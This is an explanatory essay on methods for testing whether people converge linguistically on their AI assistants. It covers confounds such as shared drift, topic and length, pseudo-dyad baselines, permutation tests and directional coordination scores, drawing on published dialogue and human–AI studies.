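# Testing whether a person and their AI converge on each other, apart from cultural drift and anchoring on AI text

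## Why similarity between a person and an AI is hard to interpret

People who talk with each other tend to talk more alike over time. They settle on the same names for things, repeat each other's sentence patterns and sometimes shift their accents. Psychologists and linguists have studied this since the 1970s, and some now ask whether people also grow more like the AI assistants they work with, in their writing and perhaps in their judgements. Convergence is an increase over time in the similarity of two parties' language, judgements or opinions. A dyad is one person and the one partner, human or AI, they interact with.

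Suppose a student writes an essay every week for three months and discusses each one with an AI assistant that remembers their earlier sessions. The assistant also writes its own version of each essay. A researcher compares the student's essay with the assistant's in the first week and again in the last, and finds the last pair more similar. This increase alone doesn't show that the assistant has changed how the student writes, because at least six different processes could produce it, and the student's writing habits need not have changed at all.

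### Six explanations for one result

Most people would probably think first of dyad-specific convergence, in which the student has moved toward this assistant more than toward comparable assistants the student never used. Suppose the two spent some weeks on essays about a city's water supply and began calling one argument "the leaky bucket". If the student keeps using the phrase in their work, and other users of the same model never write it, the student's conversations with this assistant are a good candidate for the cause.

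A model also has habits that show up with every user. If it opens most paragraphs with a concession, any regular user might pick that up and would then resemble every copy of the model, including copies that only strangers have used. This general movement toward the model is a real effect of the AI on the person, but it isn't specific to this pairing.

Shared drift is change in people generally over the same period, whether or not they used the assistant. Students' writing changes over a term, and phrases come into fashion. AI may contribute, if public writing is losing variety as more of it passes through language models, but a classmate who reads the same newspapers and has never used the assistant would drift too.

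Anchoring occurs when a value or text a person has just seen pulls their next answer toward it. A student who writes with the assistant's draft open in the next window will reuse some of its wording, but may have stopped using it by the following week. In experiments where AI suggestions shift the opinions people report shortly afterwards, the shift may also be temporary.

A person and an AI may also be similar because the AI adapted to the person. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) measured adaptation in both directions in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For a given type of word, the score is how likely a reply is to contain it when the previous turn did, minus how likely the replying party is to use it in general. In English, ChatGPT's average score for function words (such as pronouns, articles and prepositions) was .068, and its users' was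 .035. The gap was much wider for common nouns, at .442 for ChatGPT and .141 for users. ChatGPT also adapted more than its users did in the other seven languages. The users scored about as high as people do with other people. In two collections of human conversation, average scores ranged from .020 to .036 for function words and from .103 to .132 for nouns.

Those transcripts come from GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, which are several generations old. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025) compared replies that sixteen models wrote in existing dialogues with the human speakers' actual replies. The models often matched the style of the conversation more closely than the humans had, though larger models and those trained to follow instructions did so less. It is therefore unclear how strongly a current assistant adapts, although one that has stored three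 months of someone's prose has plenty of material to adapt to.

Many measures of similarity do not show the direction of influence. *Mind the Style* (2026) reports correlations of roughly .25 to .31 between the word use of a chatbot called NAVI and that of its users, for categories such as pronouns, verbs and the past tense. A correlation comes out the same whether the users followed the chatbot, the chatbot followed the users, or both followed the subject they were discussing.

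The topic of a conversation can also distort a directional measure. Suppose half the conversations in a collection are about gardening, and in those each party uses the word "soil" in 80% of turns, regardless of what the other has just written. In the remaining conversations nobody uses it. Across the whole collection, 40% of replies contain "soil", but 80% of replies to a turn containing the word do. The score described above would be .80 − .40 = .40, even though neither party influenced the other. Some of the high noun scores in WildChat presumably arise this way.

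In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-5 agents play a game in which one agent describes an abstract tangram shape and the other has to pick it out. The labels used by the two agents in a pair overlapped almost completely. But descriptions of the same shape from two different pairs, taken at similar points in their games, overlapped to a statistically indistinguishable degree. Human players had more in common with their real partners than with mismatched ones, and the difference grew as the game went on. The GPT-5 result shows that two parties can sound almost identical without their shared history contributing anything measurable. No human played with an AI, so the study leaves open how people respond to one.

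The explanations make different predictions about the student's own assistant, other people's copies of the same model, and what happens once the assistant is gone.

| Explanation | Similarity to own assistant | Similarity to other people's assistants | After the AI is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyad-specific convergence | Rises | Rises less, or not at all | The extra similarity lasts if it has become a habit, and may vanish if the user kept it for that partner |
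| General movement toward the model | Rises | Rises equally | Lasts if it has become a habit |
| Shared drift | Rises, if people are drifting toward the model's style | Rises equally, for non-users too | No change |
| Anchoring | Rises while the text is fresh | Rises as far as those assistants would have produced similar text | Fades |
| AI adapting to the user | Rises | Little or no change | The user's unaided writing is where it was |
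| Shared topic | Rises while both write on the same subject | Rises equally for assistants writing on that subject | Lasts until the subject changes |

No single column shows which process produced the similarity. Dyad-specific convergence and an adapting AI both make the student look closer to their own assistant than to other people's assistants. To tell these two apart, the researcher has to find out whether the student's writing changed. General movement toward the model and shared drift can look alike in all three columns, so separating them requires a comparison with people who never used the assistant. More than one process can also operate at once, which is likely in the student's case.

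### Influence by content and influence by history

The phrase "the AI influenced the student" can mean two things, which need different evidence. It can mean that the student changed by reading a lot of the kind of text the model produces, in which case another user of the same model would change in the same way. It can also mean that the change depends on this student's particular interactions with this assistant, so that swapping in another copy of the model would have changed the outcome.

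*Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) gives good evidence for influence by content. In the experiment, 97 people answered five customer complaints with the help of ChatGPT, which was randomly assigned to suggest either warm, empathic replies or formal ones. Each participant then discussed the task face to face with an interviewer for about five minutes, with no AI present. On average, a participant's utterance contained 3.00 of the words that the chatbot had shown that participant. Because people who have just dealt with the same complaints will share vocabulary anyway, the researchers repeated the count using the words shown to a randomly chosen participant from the opposite condition, and got 2.79. The difference was statistically significant (p = .0185).

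About 93% of the overlap would have been there whichever style of chatbot the person had used. The remaining fifth of a word per utterance is a trace of the AI's style that stayed in people's speech after they stopped using it, which most studies of live conversation cannot show. But the comparison was always between the empathic and formal conditions, so it cannot show whether a person's history with their own chatbot matters. That would require testing whether participants sounded more like their own chatbot than like one that followed the same instructions with someone else.

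An older experiment with people gives one reason to expect a shared history to add something beyond the words. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) had a speaker describe unusual figures to a partner, A, until the long descriptions became short references. The speaker then started again with a new partner, B. If B had sat in on the first conversation as a silent participant, the speaker kept using the short references. If B had only overheard the conversation, the speaker treated B much like a newcomer, although B had heard the same words. Even when B had both overheard the conversation and seen the figures, references were less efficient than with a silent participant, so B's role in the conversation mattered in addition to what B had heard.

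Whether an AI assistant can hold such a place for its user is an empirical question. Copies of one model with no memory and no information about their users differ in little except the current conversation, so a user may have little to converge on that is specific to one copy. Stored memories and personalisation make the copies differ, which makes the claim about history worth testing.

### Why people converge in conversation

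Psychologists have three main accounts of convergence between people, and each leads to different expectations about an AI partner.

One possible cause of similarity is priming. *Toward a Mechanistic Psychology of Dialogue* (Pickering and Garrod, 2004) argues that convergence is largely automatic, because understanding an utterance activates words, structures and ideas that the listener is then more likely to use. In one experiment, Dutch shopkeepers and others who were asked a question of the form "At what time do you close?" tended to answer "At five o'clock", while "What time do you close?" tended to get "Five o'clock". In another, people who had heard a partner describe "the cowboy offering the robber the banana" were more likely to use that structure in their own next description than the structure of "offering the banana to the robber". The effect was weaker when two speakers heard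 each other while addressing a third person. The basic mechanism doesn't require a human partner or a particular one. If priming were the only cause, a user would pick up whatever the assistant had just written, and would have picked it up from another copy of the assistant as well.

Howard Giles and others began developing the social accommodation account in the 1970s. Gallois, Ogay and Giles (2005), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, describe convergence as a strategy, conscious or not, that speakers use to be more likeable or easier to understand. Speakers may also diverge to mark that they belong to a different group. Research in this tradition found that in conversations between people of unequal status, those of lower status spoke faster and with a more standard accent, while those of higher status did the reverse. Their speech was moving apart by objective measures, but both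 sides believed they were converging because each was aiming at a stereotype of how the other group talks. A user could likewise drift toward an idea of how AI writes, and would then be no closer to their own assistant than to anyone else's.

People's beliefs about a machine seem to change how they talk to it. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) reviews experiments in which people reused a computer's words more when they believed it was a basic system rather than an advanced one, although the two behaved identically. Wu and Cai expect this extra alignment to weaken with language models, because few people regard them as poor users of language. This fits the finding that users adapt to ChatGPT about as much as to a person. *Communication Accommodation Theory* (Giles and Gardikiotis, 2025) now treats accommodation with and through technology as a separate stage of the theory.

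The third account concerns agreements between particular partners. Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark (1996) called these conceptual pacts, meaning temporary, usually unspoken agreements about what to call a thing and so how to think of it. One pair playing the tangram game starts with a long description of an orange, dinosaur-like figure and ends with "the dinosaur". Another pair may end with a different name. Brennan and Clark found that people in separate conversations had only about a 10% chance of choosing the same term for the same common object, while people within a conversation mostly stuck to one. Wang and colleagues use "convention" only for a usage that a whole community shares and that outlasts any one pair. A phrase that a model uses with all its users is closer to a convention, whereas "the leaky bucket" is closer to a pact.

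Researchers have long disputed how much of convergence is priming and how much depends on the partner. Brennan and Metzing (2004), in *Two steps forward, one step back*, objected that the priming account ignores flexible, partner-specific processing. Experiments support this objection, showing that listeners find a new name for a familiar object harder to follow when it comes from the partner with whom they settled on the old name than when it comes from someone else. Tests that take the AI away can therefore miss convergence. A student who settles on terms with an assistant but drops them when writing for a professor has converged on a partner, yet would show no trace of it in an unaided essay.

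### Similar wording and similar thinking

The evidence so far has mostly been about words, which leaves open whether two parties think alike. Pickering and Garrod distinguish the words and grammar of an utterance from the situation model, a person's mental picture of what is under discussion (who is involved, where, when and why). They hold that alignment at one level encourages alignment at the others, but that it can fail, as when two people chat about "John" without realising that each has a different John in mind. Two people arguing over the Conservative and Labour parties must use the names in the same way to disagree at all, so their shared vocabulary is no sign that either is persuading the other.

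In *Full alignment of some but not all representations in dialogue*, a commentary on that paper, Branigan makes a sharper distinction. In Branigan's view, speakers can align fully on linguistic forms, but their situation models align only in part, because each speaker has only indirect evidence of the other's model, through language.

The student's essays might take on the assistant's rhythm and frequent connectives without any change in the student's views. The student might also adopt the assistant's view of water pricing but defend it in prose unlike the assistant's, and a comparison of wording would then miss the more important change. Claims about thinking therefore require measuring judgements or opinions directly, and the six rival explanations apply to those measurements just as they do to wording.

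### The question a test has to answer

The claim that this student converged on this assistant is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. It means that the student's unaided work is closer to this assistant's than it would be if the student had spent the same three months on the same subjects with another copy of the same model, one that shared none of the pair's history.

Each part of the question is there to remove a rival. Unaided work, done after some delay, takes away the pull of text just seen. The same three months deal with shared drift, and the same subjects with topic. Another copy of the same model would have passed on the model's general habits equally well, so whatever is left over belongs to the pair. To exclude the assistant's own adaptation, both versions of the student have to face the same fixed set of the assistant's outputs. If *S* stands for similarity to that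 fixed set, the quantity of interest is

*S*(student after three months with this assistant) − *S*(same student after three months with the other copy).

Nobody can observe both terms, because the student lives through only one of the two histories. A researcher has to estimate the missing term from other people and their assistants, and the estimate is more accurate the more closely those pairs match this one in task, subject and period.

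## Comparing real partners with mismatched ones

Researchers can compare real pairs with pseudo-dyads, which are artificial pairs made by matching one party's contributions with those of someone else's partner. They have mostly used this method to study conversations between people.

### Building the pairs

Ghaleb, Rasenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing Cross-Speaker Convergence in Face-to-Face Dialogue*, studied 66 pairs of Dutch speakers who hadn't met before. One person described an odd three-dimensional object called a fribble, and the other had to pick it out from sixteen. They played six rounds, swapping roles as they went. The researchers gathered everything a pair said about a given fribble, reduced the content words to their base forms and searched for expressions both people used, such as "boiler" or "book on top". They threw out expressions a pair used for several fribbles,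 because a phrase like "the main part" doesn't show that two people have agreed on a name.

Each pseudo-dyad paired a speaker from one conversation with a speaker from another, keeping their roles and lining up what the two had said about the same fribble. The same search found a shared expression in 34% of utterances in the real conversations and 14% in the artificial ones. So about two fifths of the sharing would have happened between people who never spoke to each other, presumably because the fribbles invite certain descriptions. The real figure also rose from 27% in the first round to 37% in the last, while the artificial one stayed flat.

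The same steps work for people and AI assistants. A researcher scores the user's writing against text by the user's own assistant, scores the same writing in the same way against text by other users' assistants, and subtracts. Let *u*ᵢ be what user *i* wrote, *a*ⱼ what user *j*'s assistant wrote, and *S* the similarity score. Let *M*ᵢ be the set of other assistants that make a fair comparison for user *i*, and *m*ᵢ the number of assistants in it. The within-versus-between gap for that user is

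*G*ᵢ = *S*(*u*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) − (1/*m*ᵢ) × Σ *S*(*u*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ), summing over every *j* in *M*ᵢ.

The group estimate is the average of *G*ᵢ over all users. The main difficulty is deciding which assistants to include in *M*ᵢ.

A gap between real and mismatched pairs at one moment doesn't show convergence, since the real partners may have been alike when they met. Ghaleb and colleagues could check this because each person had also named every fribble alone, in one to three words, before and after the game. On a scale from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words), the similarity of real partners' names rose from .06 to .43. For mismatched people it didn't change, and was .07 afterwards. A test of the student and the assistant similarly needs individual work from before and after, with a baseline. But the instructions in the fribble study asked for a name that would let the partner identify the object,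 so people were still addressing their partner. They may have dropped "boiler" as soon as they had to describe the object to anyone else.

### Random partners and the problem of topic

The simplest way to choose a mismatched partner is at random. Suppose four students each work on an essay with their own assistant, two writing about a city's water supply and two about school meals. The scores in this table are invented.

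| Student | Essay topic | Own assistant | Other assistant on the same topic | Assistants on the other topic (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Water supply | .62 | .56 | .41 |
| 2 | Water supply | .60 | .54 | .40 |
| 3 | School meals | .58 | .54 | .40 |
| 4 | School meals | .60 | .52 | .41 |
| Average | | .60 | .54 | .405 |

If the mismatched partner can be any other assistant, the average mismatched score is .45 and the gap is .60 − .45 = .15. If it must be the assistant that worked on the same topic, the gap is .60 − .54 = .06. With random pairing, .09 of the gap would therefore come from the shared topic but be mistaken for convergence.

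Something like this seems to happen in real conversations with AI. In *Who Accommodates Whom?*, Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026) compared the function words in each user message with those in the assistant's preceding message, and then with those in an assistant message drawn at random from another conversation, whatever its topic. They used 1,319 long English conversations with GPT-4o from the WildChat collection. Users were closer to their own assistant by .037 on average. The gap was .055 in conversations about coding and .061 in creative writing, but only .018 in the mixed group that matched none of the topic keywords. Chen and colleagues attribute the high figures for constrained tasks such as coding to topic. Researchers use function words because they're supposed to reflect style more than subject matter, but even these seem to vary with the task.

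Words tied to a topic are much worse evidence of convergence, because any two people discussing the same senator would share proper nouns. Blevins and colleagues compared real human replies with lines drawn at random from the same collection. The real replies shared more proper nouns with the previous turn in all three collections, but matched its length more closely in only one. They matched it more closely on eight of nine types of function word in radio interviews, but on only one in film scripts. A random baseline can therefore be very easy to beat on one measure and hard to beat on another in the same conversations.

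A researcher running an experiment can avoid much of this trouble by setting everyone the same topics in the same weeks. Each person can then be fairly compared with any other participant's assistant. A researcher using old transcripts has to look for partners who happened to discuss the same thing, and may find few.

### Keeping the order of a conversation

People also talk differently at the start of a conversation than at the end, so it matters which turns the researcher compares. *ALIGN* (Duran, Paxton and Fusaroli, 2019) describes a free software package of the same name and discusses two kinds of baseline.

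A shuffled baseline puts the turns of one conversation in random order. Each speaker's vocabulary stays the same, so comparing the real conversation with the shuffled one can show whether people respond to what they have just heard. But since the speakers are still the original pair, the comparison can't show whether the partner matters. Two people who settle on "boiler" early and use it throughout would score about as high after shuffling as before.

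A surrogate baseline pairs speakers from different conversations to form pseudo-dyads. ALIGN follows the first speaker's first turn with the second speaker's second turn, and so on until the shorter conversation ends. This compares openings with openings, although the end of a short conversation may line up with the middle of a long one. Duran and colleagues recommend keeping the turns in order because it is more conservative, but they note that researchers have no clear consensus on which baseline suits which data.

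They tried the package on conversations in which one member of each pair was secretly arguing for the opposite of their real opinion. The program scored how similar each reply was to the turn before it, in wording (pairs of adjacent words), in meaning (the position of the words in a map built from a large body of news text) and in grammar (sequences of parts of speech). These are the secret arguers' average scores in conversations where the pair appeared to agree:

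| Measure | Real partners | Mismatched partners |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | .082 | .045 |
| Meaning | .688 | .636 |
| Grammar (pairs of parts of speech) | .280 | .274 |

Real partners score high on meaning and very low on wording (first column), but mismatched pairs, who never met, get over nine tenths of the same meaning score (second column). The real partners' wording score is nearly double that of the mismatched pairs. For grammar, the analysis found no reliable difference on this measure, though it did find one for sequences of three parts of speech.

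Differences in topic may inflate even these gaps between real and mismatched partners. Duran and colleagues drew mismatched partners from the same experimental condition, but conditions grouped pairs by whether they were agreeing or disagreeing, not by what they discussed. If one pair discussed abortion and another discussed the legalisation of marijuana, the difference in topic would explain some of the gap in wording and meaning.

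### When real partners score below chance

The baseline can even reverse a finding. *Divergence in Dialogue* (Healey, Purver and Howes, 2014) examined two collections of everyday British conversation, with 6,616 and 95,169 turns. It measured how much grammatical structure each turn shared with the partner's five preceding turns. To estimate the chance level, it kept each person's turns in sequence and replaced the partner's turns with turns drawn at random from the rest of the collection.

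In one conversation a speaker remarked "it looks a good vehicle yeah" and the partner answered "it does very handy". The structural similarity between the remark and the answer was .12, compared with .33 between the same remark and a stranger's line from a different conversation, "oh we must try it it was so good grilled". On average, after an adjustment for shared words, real replies were less similar in structure to the turn before them than random lines were, by .024 in the smaller collection and .011 in the larger. Similarity to turns further back was closer to the chance level.

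Without a calculated chance level, all the similarities between real partners in that study would have looked like mild convergence. Healey and colleagues conclude that people do reuse some of each other's words, but put them into new structures to contrast, correct or elaborate. They think this outweighs the priming that psychologists find in the laboratory. A more mundane explanation, which they partly acknowledge, is that answers rarely have the same structure as the questions they follow. A randomly drawn line might be another question, which would match the first question better than a real answer does. Using other people's answers to similar questions as the baseline would remove this effect, and might show much less divergence.

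Studies of Switchboard, a large collection of telephone conversations between strangers, disagree about whether partners' language is more or less alike than in random pairings. *Who Accommodates Whom?* reports that adjacent turns in 500 of these conversations were less alike than random turns, by .031 for function words and .014 for grammar. *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner* (2025) examined 650 conversations and found the opposite for grammar. The odds of using the same structures were about 26% higher for two people in the same conversation than for two people in different conversations, after adjusting for how common each structure is.

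These results can both be right. The second study looked for adaptation over the course of a conversation, while the first compared neighbouring turns, where one person is often telling a long story and the other just says "uh-huh". Two speakers could come to use the same range of structures and still avoid using the same one twice in a row. The claim about the student and the assistant concerns their habits over three months, so measuring how closely each message echoes the last would not test it.

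### Matching too closely

Matching on every available variable can erase real convergence, because some of those variables are themselves results of convergence. Researchers may still be inclined to do it after seeing how much topic and position can distort the gap.

Length is an example, because people who share a name for an object need fewer words to describe it in late rounds. A researcher who accepts only mismatched partners with equally short descriptions will tend to pick pairs that have also settled on a name, and may have to leave out late rounds that have no counterpart. Matching on outcome causes the same problem. Pairs succeed partly because they understand each other's terms, so comparing successes only with successes removes some of the benefit the researcher wanted to detect.

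*Divergence in Dialogue* adjusts for shared words, which suits its question of whether people repeat structure independently of words. But a student who picks up phrases the assistant often uses will also pick up the grammar of those phrases, and the adjustment would attribute all of that grammar to vocabulary. A study of whether the student has come to write like the assistant should report the result with and without the adjustment.

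In the extreme case, the mismatched partner is the assistant whose prose is closest to that of the student's own assistant. As the two assistants become identical, the gap must shrink to zero, however the student has changed.

A reasonable rule is to match on what was fixed before the conversation began: the assigned topic, the task, the week, the model version and its instructions. The version is easy to overlook, but if half the participants' assistants were updated in the sixth week, a student on the new version could look close to their own assistant because many of the others still ran the old one. Length and outcome belong in a second analysis, which shows how much the result depends on them.

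Even with perfect matching, this comparison misses any shift toward the model that all users share. If all four students in the table pick up one of the model's habits, their scores rise equally against every assistant and the gap stays at .06. The gap could therefore be zero even if the model had a large effect on its users.

Researchers also re-pair students and assistants after collecting the data, so no student in a pseudo-dyad worked with the mismatched assistant. The method therefore can't show what the student would have written after working with it. To test that, an experimenter has to give people an assistant that has another user's information from the start.

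### How many pairings to draw

Drawing only one random partner per turn makes the baseline noisy. Chen and colleagues used a regression on turn number to test whether the gap between users and their own assistant grows over a conversation. They ran the analysis on the full set of conversations with two separately written programs, each of which drew one random partner for every turn. One program gave *p* = .056 and the other *p* = .003, so only the second result was significant at the .05 level.

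They attribute the difference to which partners were randomly drawn, and they repeated the second analysis with ten sets of random partners. All ten results were significant, with estimates from .0028 to .0047. This is reassuring, but the first program's estimate of about .002 falls outside that range. Either the estimate varies more across draws than the ten sets show, or the two programs differed in some other way.

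Averaging over every eligible pairing, as ALIGN does by default, keeps the result from depending on which pairings are drawn by chance. With 24 dyads, each user can be compared with 23 other assistants, which makes 24 × 23 = 552 mismatched pairs. These pairs all come from the same 24 conversations, and one unusual assistant appears in 23 of them, so they are not 552 independent observations.

A permutation test of whole dyads deals with this. The researcher keeps each student's writing together and each assistant's writing together, randomly reassigns the assistants to the students, and recalculates the average similarity. After many reassignments, the *p*-value is the share of assignments, counting the real one, whose average similarity is at least as high as the real one's. If it makes no difference which student had which assistant, the real assignment's average should be typical of the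 others.

With four students, there are 24 possible ways to assign the assistants. In the invented data, the real assignment scores highest, so *p* = 1/24, or .042. But most of the other assignments pair a student who wrote about water with an assistant that wrote about school meals, so shared topic could again explain some of the real assignment's higher score. If assistants can only change places within a topic, there are just four possible assignments, and the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/4. All four students are closest to their own assistant, but the study is too small to show that this isn't due to chance.

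Ignoring topic can produce a false positive. With six students on three topics, 8 of the 720 possible assignments pair every student with an assistant on the right topic. If only topic mattered, the real assignment would still be among the top eight, giving a *p*-value of about .01. If all six students had written on the same topic, the researcher could use all 720 assignments without this problem, which is another reason to give everyone the same topics.

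### People and GPT-5 agents naming tangrams

The tangram study with GPT-5 agents used stricter matching than any of the work described so far. The human data came from existing recordings of 42 pairs playing the game. For comparison, 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents played the same game in writing, under similar instructions and with no penalty for long descriptions.

To measure shared vocabulary, they looked for words and phrases that both members of a pair had used, leaving out function words and very common ones. They grouped near-equivalents, so "the angular piece" and "angular shape" counted as one term. A turn counted as shared if it contained at least one of its pair's shared terms.

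Each pseudo-dyad combined rounds from two real pairs. The matched rounds had to concern the same shape and come from positions no more than two rounds apart in their games. The algorithm first searched for rounds with a similar number of turns and the same outcome, and relaxed those requirements if it found none. The rounds had exactly the same position in 82% of GPT-5 matches and 42% of human ones, and nearly all the rest were one round apart. Both rounds had ended in success in 95% of the GPT-5 matches and 99.5% of the human ones.

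| | Real human pairs | Human pseudo-dyads | Real GPT-5 pairs | GPT-5 pseudo-dyads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 42 | 21 | 45 | 20 |
| Rounds (matched rounds for pseudo-dyads) | 3,288 | 204 | 905 | 238 |
| Shared terms per pair | 11.98 | 0.52 | 68.47 | 26.35 |
| Turns with a shared term | About one in five | Rare | 97.9% | 98.2% |

For humans, the odds that a turn contained a shared term were 6.85 times as high in real pairs as in pseudo-dyads. The share of such turns in real pairs grew from about 10% in the first few rounds to over 30% by the thirtieth, while it stayed near zero in the pseudo-dyads. For GPT-5, the odds ratio was 1.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.99 to 1.61, so the data are compatible with no difference. The raw averages were slightly higher in the pseudo-dyads.

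When human players described a shape for the second time, their descriptions shrank from 29 words to 15 on average, while GPT-5's went from 72 to 69. Humans needed about five turns per correct guess early on and about two later, while GPT-5 needed about two throughout. The GPT-5 agents got 95% of rounds right by describing each shape exhaustively every time, with phrases like "lime-green three-pronged crown", so they had little need for private names like the humans' "the batman".

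The comparison doesn't rule out that GPT-5 pairs develop something of their own, because long turns alone can bring the overlap close to the maximum with any partner. An agent's turn averaged about 59 words or word fragments, against 7 for a human's. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each word had a 7% chance of being one that the other party also uses. A seven-word turn would then contain at least one such word 1 − .93⁷ = 40% of the time, and a 59-word turn would contain one 1 − .93⁵⁹, or nearly 99%, of the time.

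Near that maximum, there's hardly any room for a difference to appear. GPT-5's pseudo-dyads already score 98.2%, and an effect as strong as the human one (an odds ratio of 6.85) would raise that only to 99.7%. The comparison therefore depends on the roughly 2% of turns that contain no shared term, probably around ten turns in the pseudo-dyads. The researchers argue that long descriptions can't explain the missing partner effect, since a shared history should raise overlap even between wordy partners. That is true in principle, but this measure could barely have detected the increase. On a second measure, which counted how often shared terms came up in each round, the real GPT-5 pairs scored modestly higher than the pseudo-dyads in the middle of the game.

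The agents also had little history to draw on. Their games ended when they first broke a rule about labels, after 20 rounds on average, compared with 78 for humans. Each shape was the target an average of 1.72 times per GPT-5 game, so many of them never came up a second time.

The human result is much clearer, but its size is uncertain. The algorithm used each pair at most once, so the 42 pairs yielded only 21 pseudo-dyads, with about ten matched rounds each. Real pairs played nearly eight times as many rounds, and a word is more likely to appear on both sides of a longer conversation, so some of the 6.85 may come from the difference in length. Only 8 of the 21 pseudo-dyads had any shared words, so the reported interval of 6.51 to 7.20 looks too narrow, and resampling whole pairs would probably widen it considerably. These problems are unlikely to account for the whole gap.

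The matching also discarded 1,016 human rounds in which the guesser made a choice without speaking. In some of these, a short name presumably worked at once. If so, the matching left out some of the best examples of convergence between partners.

Other experiments suggest that we shouldn't treat GPT-5's behaviour here as a fixed property of AI models. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a different matching game. AI pairs started with about three times as many words as human pairs and didn't use fewer as the game went on, and at least 60% of their vocabulary overlapped in every round. But in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (2026), AI pairs on a similar task improved to near-perfect accuracy and outperformed humans. To explain the conflicting results, the paper examines how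 much depends on the prompts and how much on the task.

The tangram study included no human–AI pairs. Its researchers name these as the next step and point to the matching game just mentioned, which did include them. Applying their measure to a person and an assistant would bring the ceiling back. In the conversations that *Who Accommodates Whom?* analysed, the median user message had 18 words and the median assistant message had 271. With replies that long, a short user message will share something with almost any assistant's reply. A better score would measure the proportion of the user's own words that come from their assistant, counting only terms that other people's assistants rarely used on the same topic.

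## Measuring who moves toward whom, and whether the gap grows

The gap between real and mismatched partners depends on what the researcher counts as similar. A student might start addressing readers as "you" because the assistant does, without borrowing any of its nouns, or might borrow its nouns without changing how they build sentences. Studies of people and AI mostly score function words, shared content words, grammar or overall meaning. Text length and topic distort all these measures to different degrees.

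### What each measure picks up

Function words are the most common choice. Researchers usually count them with a dictionary called LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), which sorts them into categories such as articles, negations and personal pronouns. Blevins and colleagues compared turns with a standard style-matching formula. If *a* and *b* are the shares of each turn's words that fall into a category, the score is

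1 − |*a* − *b*| / (*a* + *b*).

If articles make up 6% of the assistant's words and 4% of the student's, the score is 1 − .02/.10 = .80. But people often send an assistant very short messages, in which a single article can move the score across almost the whole scale. In an 18-word message, one article makes a rate of 5.6%, which scores .96 against the assistant's 6%. Without that article, the score is 0. So only averages over many messages mean much.

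Chen and colleagues listed each turn's rates for ten categories of function words and took the cosine of the angle between two turns' lists. The cosine is 1 when the turns use the categories in the same proportions and 0 when they have no category in common. It measures differences in the mix of function words, but a short message still gives only a very rough estimate of its writer's mix.

A common score for content words divides the number of distinct words that two turns share by the number that appear in either. If a user's message has 15 distinct words and the assistant's reply has 150, the score is only 15/150 = .10 even when the reply contains every one of the user's words. Dividing by the number of distinct words in the user's message instead would give 1. Topic is a bigger problem than length. Blevins tried to limit its effect by taking the 100 most frequent nouns that have at least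 one synonym, so that using the noun is a choice. But the English list includes "code", "character" and "market", and someone asking for help with a program has little choice about saying "code".

To compare grammar, Chen and colleagues ran 500 conversations through a program that finds which words depend on which. It records patterns such as a noun with an adjective attached, and the score is the share of patterns two turns have in common. Users scored .022 higher with their own assistant than with a random one, and this gap did not reliably grow over the conversation. Length affects this score too, because a long reply contains many more patterns than a short message can.

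Sentence embeddings are the usual measure of meaning. A language model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. "Water is too cheap" and "households pay too little for water" should get similar lists, although they share only one content word. But passages about water prices by two strangers will also get similar lists, even if one wants prices raised and the other wants them cut. Embeddings therefore need a comparison with topic-matched partners more than any other measure does, and they are a poor substitute for asking people what they think.

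### When length looks like style

Longer turns tend to get longer replies, and a longer text is more likely to contain any given feature. *Understanding Confounding Effects in Linguistic Coordination* (Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2014) uses the example of words whose second letter is "r". Nobody imitates another person's use of such words, but two people whose turns grow and shrink together would appear to.

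Gao and colleagues examined 51,498 utterances from Supreme Court hearings and over 30,000 from discussions among Wikipedia editors. They measured how much knowing whether one turn contains a type of function word helps predict whether the reply does. When lawyers replied to judges, accounting for reply length shrank this measure by factors of about five to seven for impersonal pronouns, articles and auxiliary verbs. When judges replied to lawyers, it shrank the measure almost to zero for five of the eight types of function word.

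Researchers found that lawyers matched judges more than judges matched lawyers, and interpreted this as a sign of status. Most of that difference disappeared after accounting for the length of their utterances. Length could distort comparisons between a person and an AI even more, because their messages differ in length far more than those of lawyers and judges.

The matching of length was real, though. When Gao and colleagues shuffled one party's turns within a conversation, the link between the lengths of neighbouring turns weakened. A student who starts writing longer messages because the assistant does has converged on it in length. Longer messages also contain more articles and prepositions, so treating those extra words as further evidence would count the same change twice.

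### A score with a direction

Blevins took the score used on WildChat from Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee (2011), in *Chameleons in imagined conversations*. When B replies to A, B's score for a feature is

P(B uses the feature, given that A just did) − P(B uses the feature).

Because the score subtracts B's usual rate, B gets no credit for hedging after A hedges if B hedges in every message. Unlike a correlation, the score also treats the two parties differently. If A says only "What?" and B answers with a sentence containing an article, a correlation counts that as a mismatch, although B has hardly failed to adapt.

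Take an invented set of 100 exchanges in each direction between the student and the assistant, with hedges such as "perhaps" as the feature.

| | Student replying to assistant | Assistant replying to student |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's turns with a hedge | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Hedged replies to those turns | 24 of 60 (.40) | 24 of 30 (.80) |
| Hedged replies to the other turns | 6 of 40 (.15) | 36 of 70 (.51) |
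| Hedged replies overall | 30 of 100 (.30) | 60 of 100 (.60) |
| Score | .40 − .30 = .10 | .80 − .60 = .20 |

The assistant's score is twice the student's, mostly because the assistant hedges more often to begin with. A hedge from the assistant raises the student's chance of hedging by .25 (from .15 to .40), and a hedge from the student raises the assistant's by nearly the same amount, .29. The score multiplies each of these differences by the share of the partner's turns that lack a hedge, which gives .25 × .40 = .10 for the student and .29 × .70 = .20 for the assistant.

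Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee point out that the score can fall as a feature becomes more common in the first speaker's turns. In seminar slides on measures of alignment, Noble (2018) says that the score usefully allows for each speaker's usual rate, but is sensitive to utterance length and doesn't support comparisons between different types of word.

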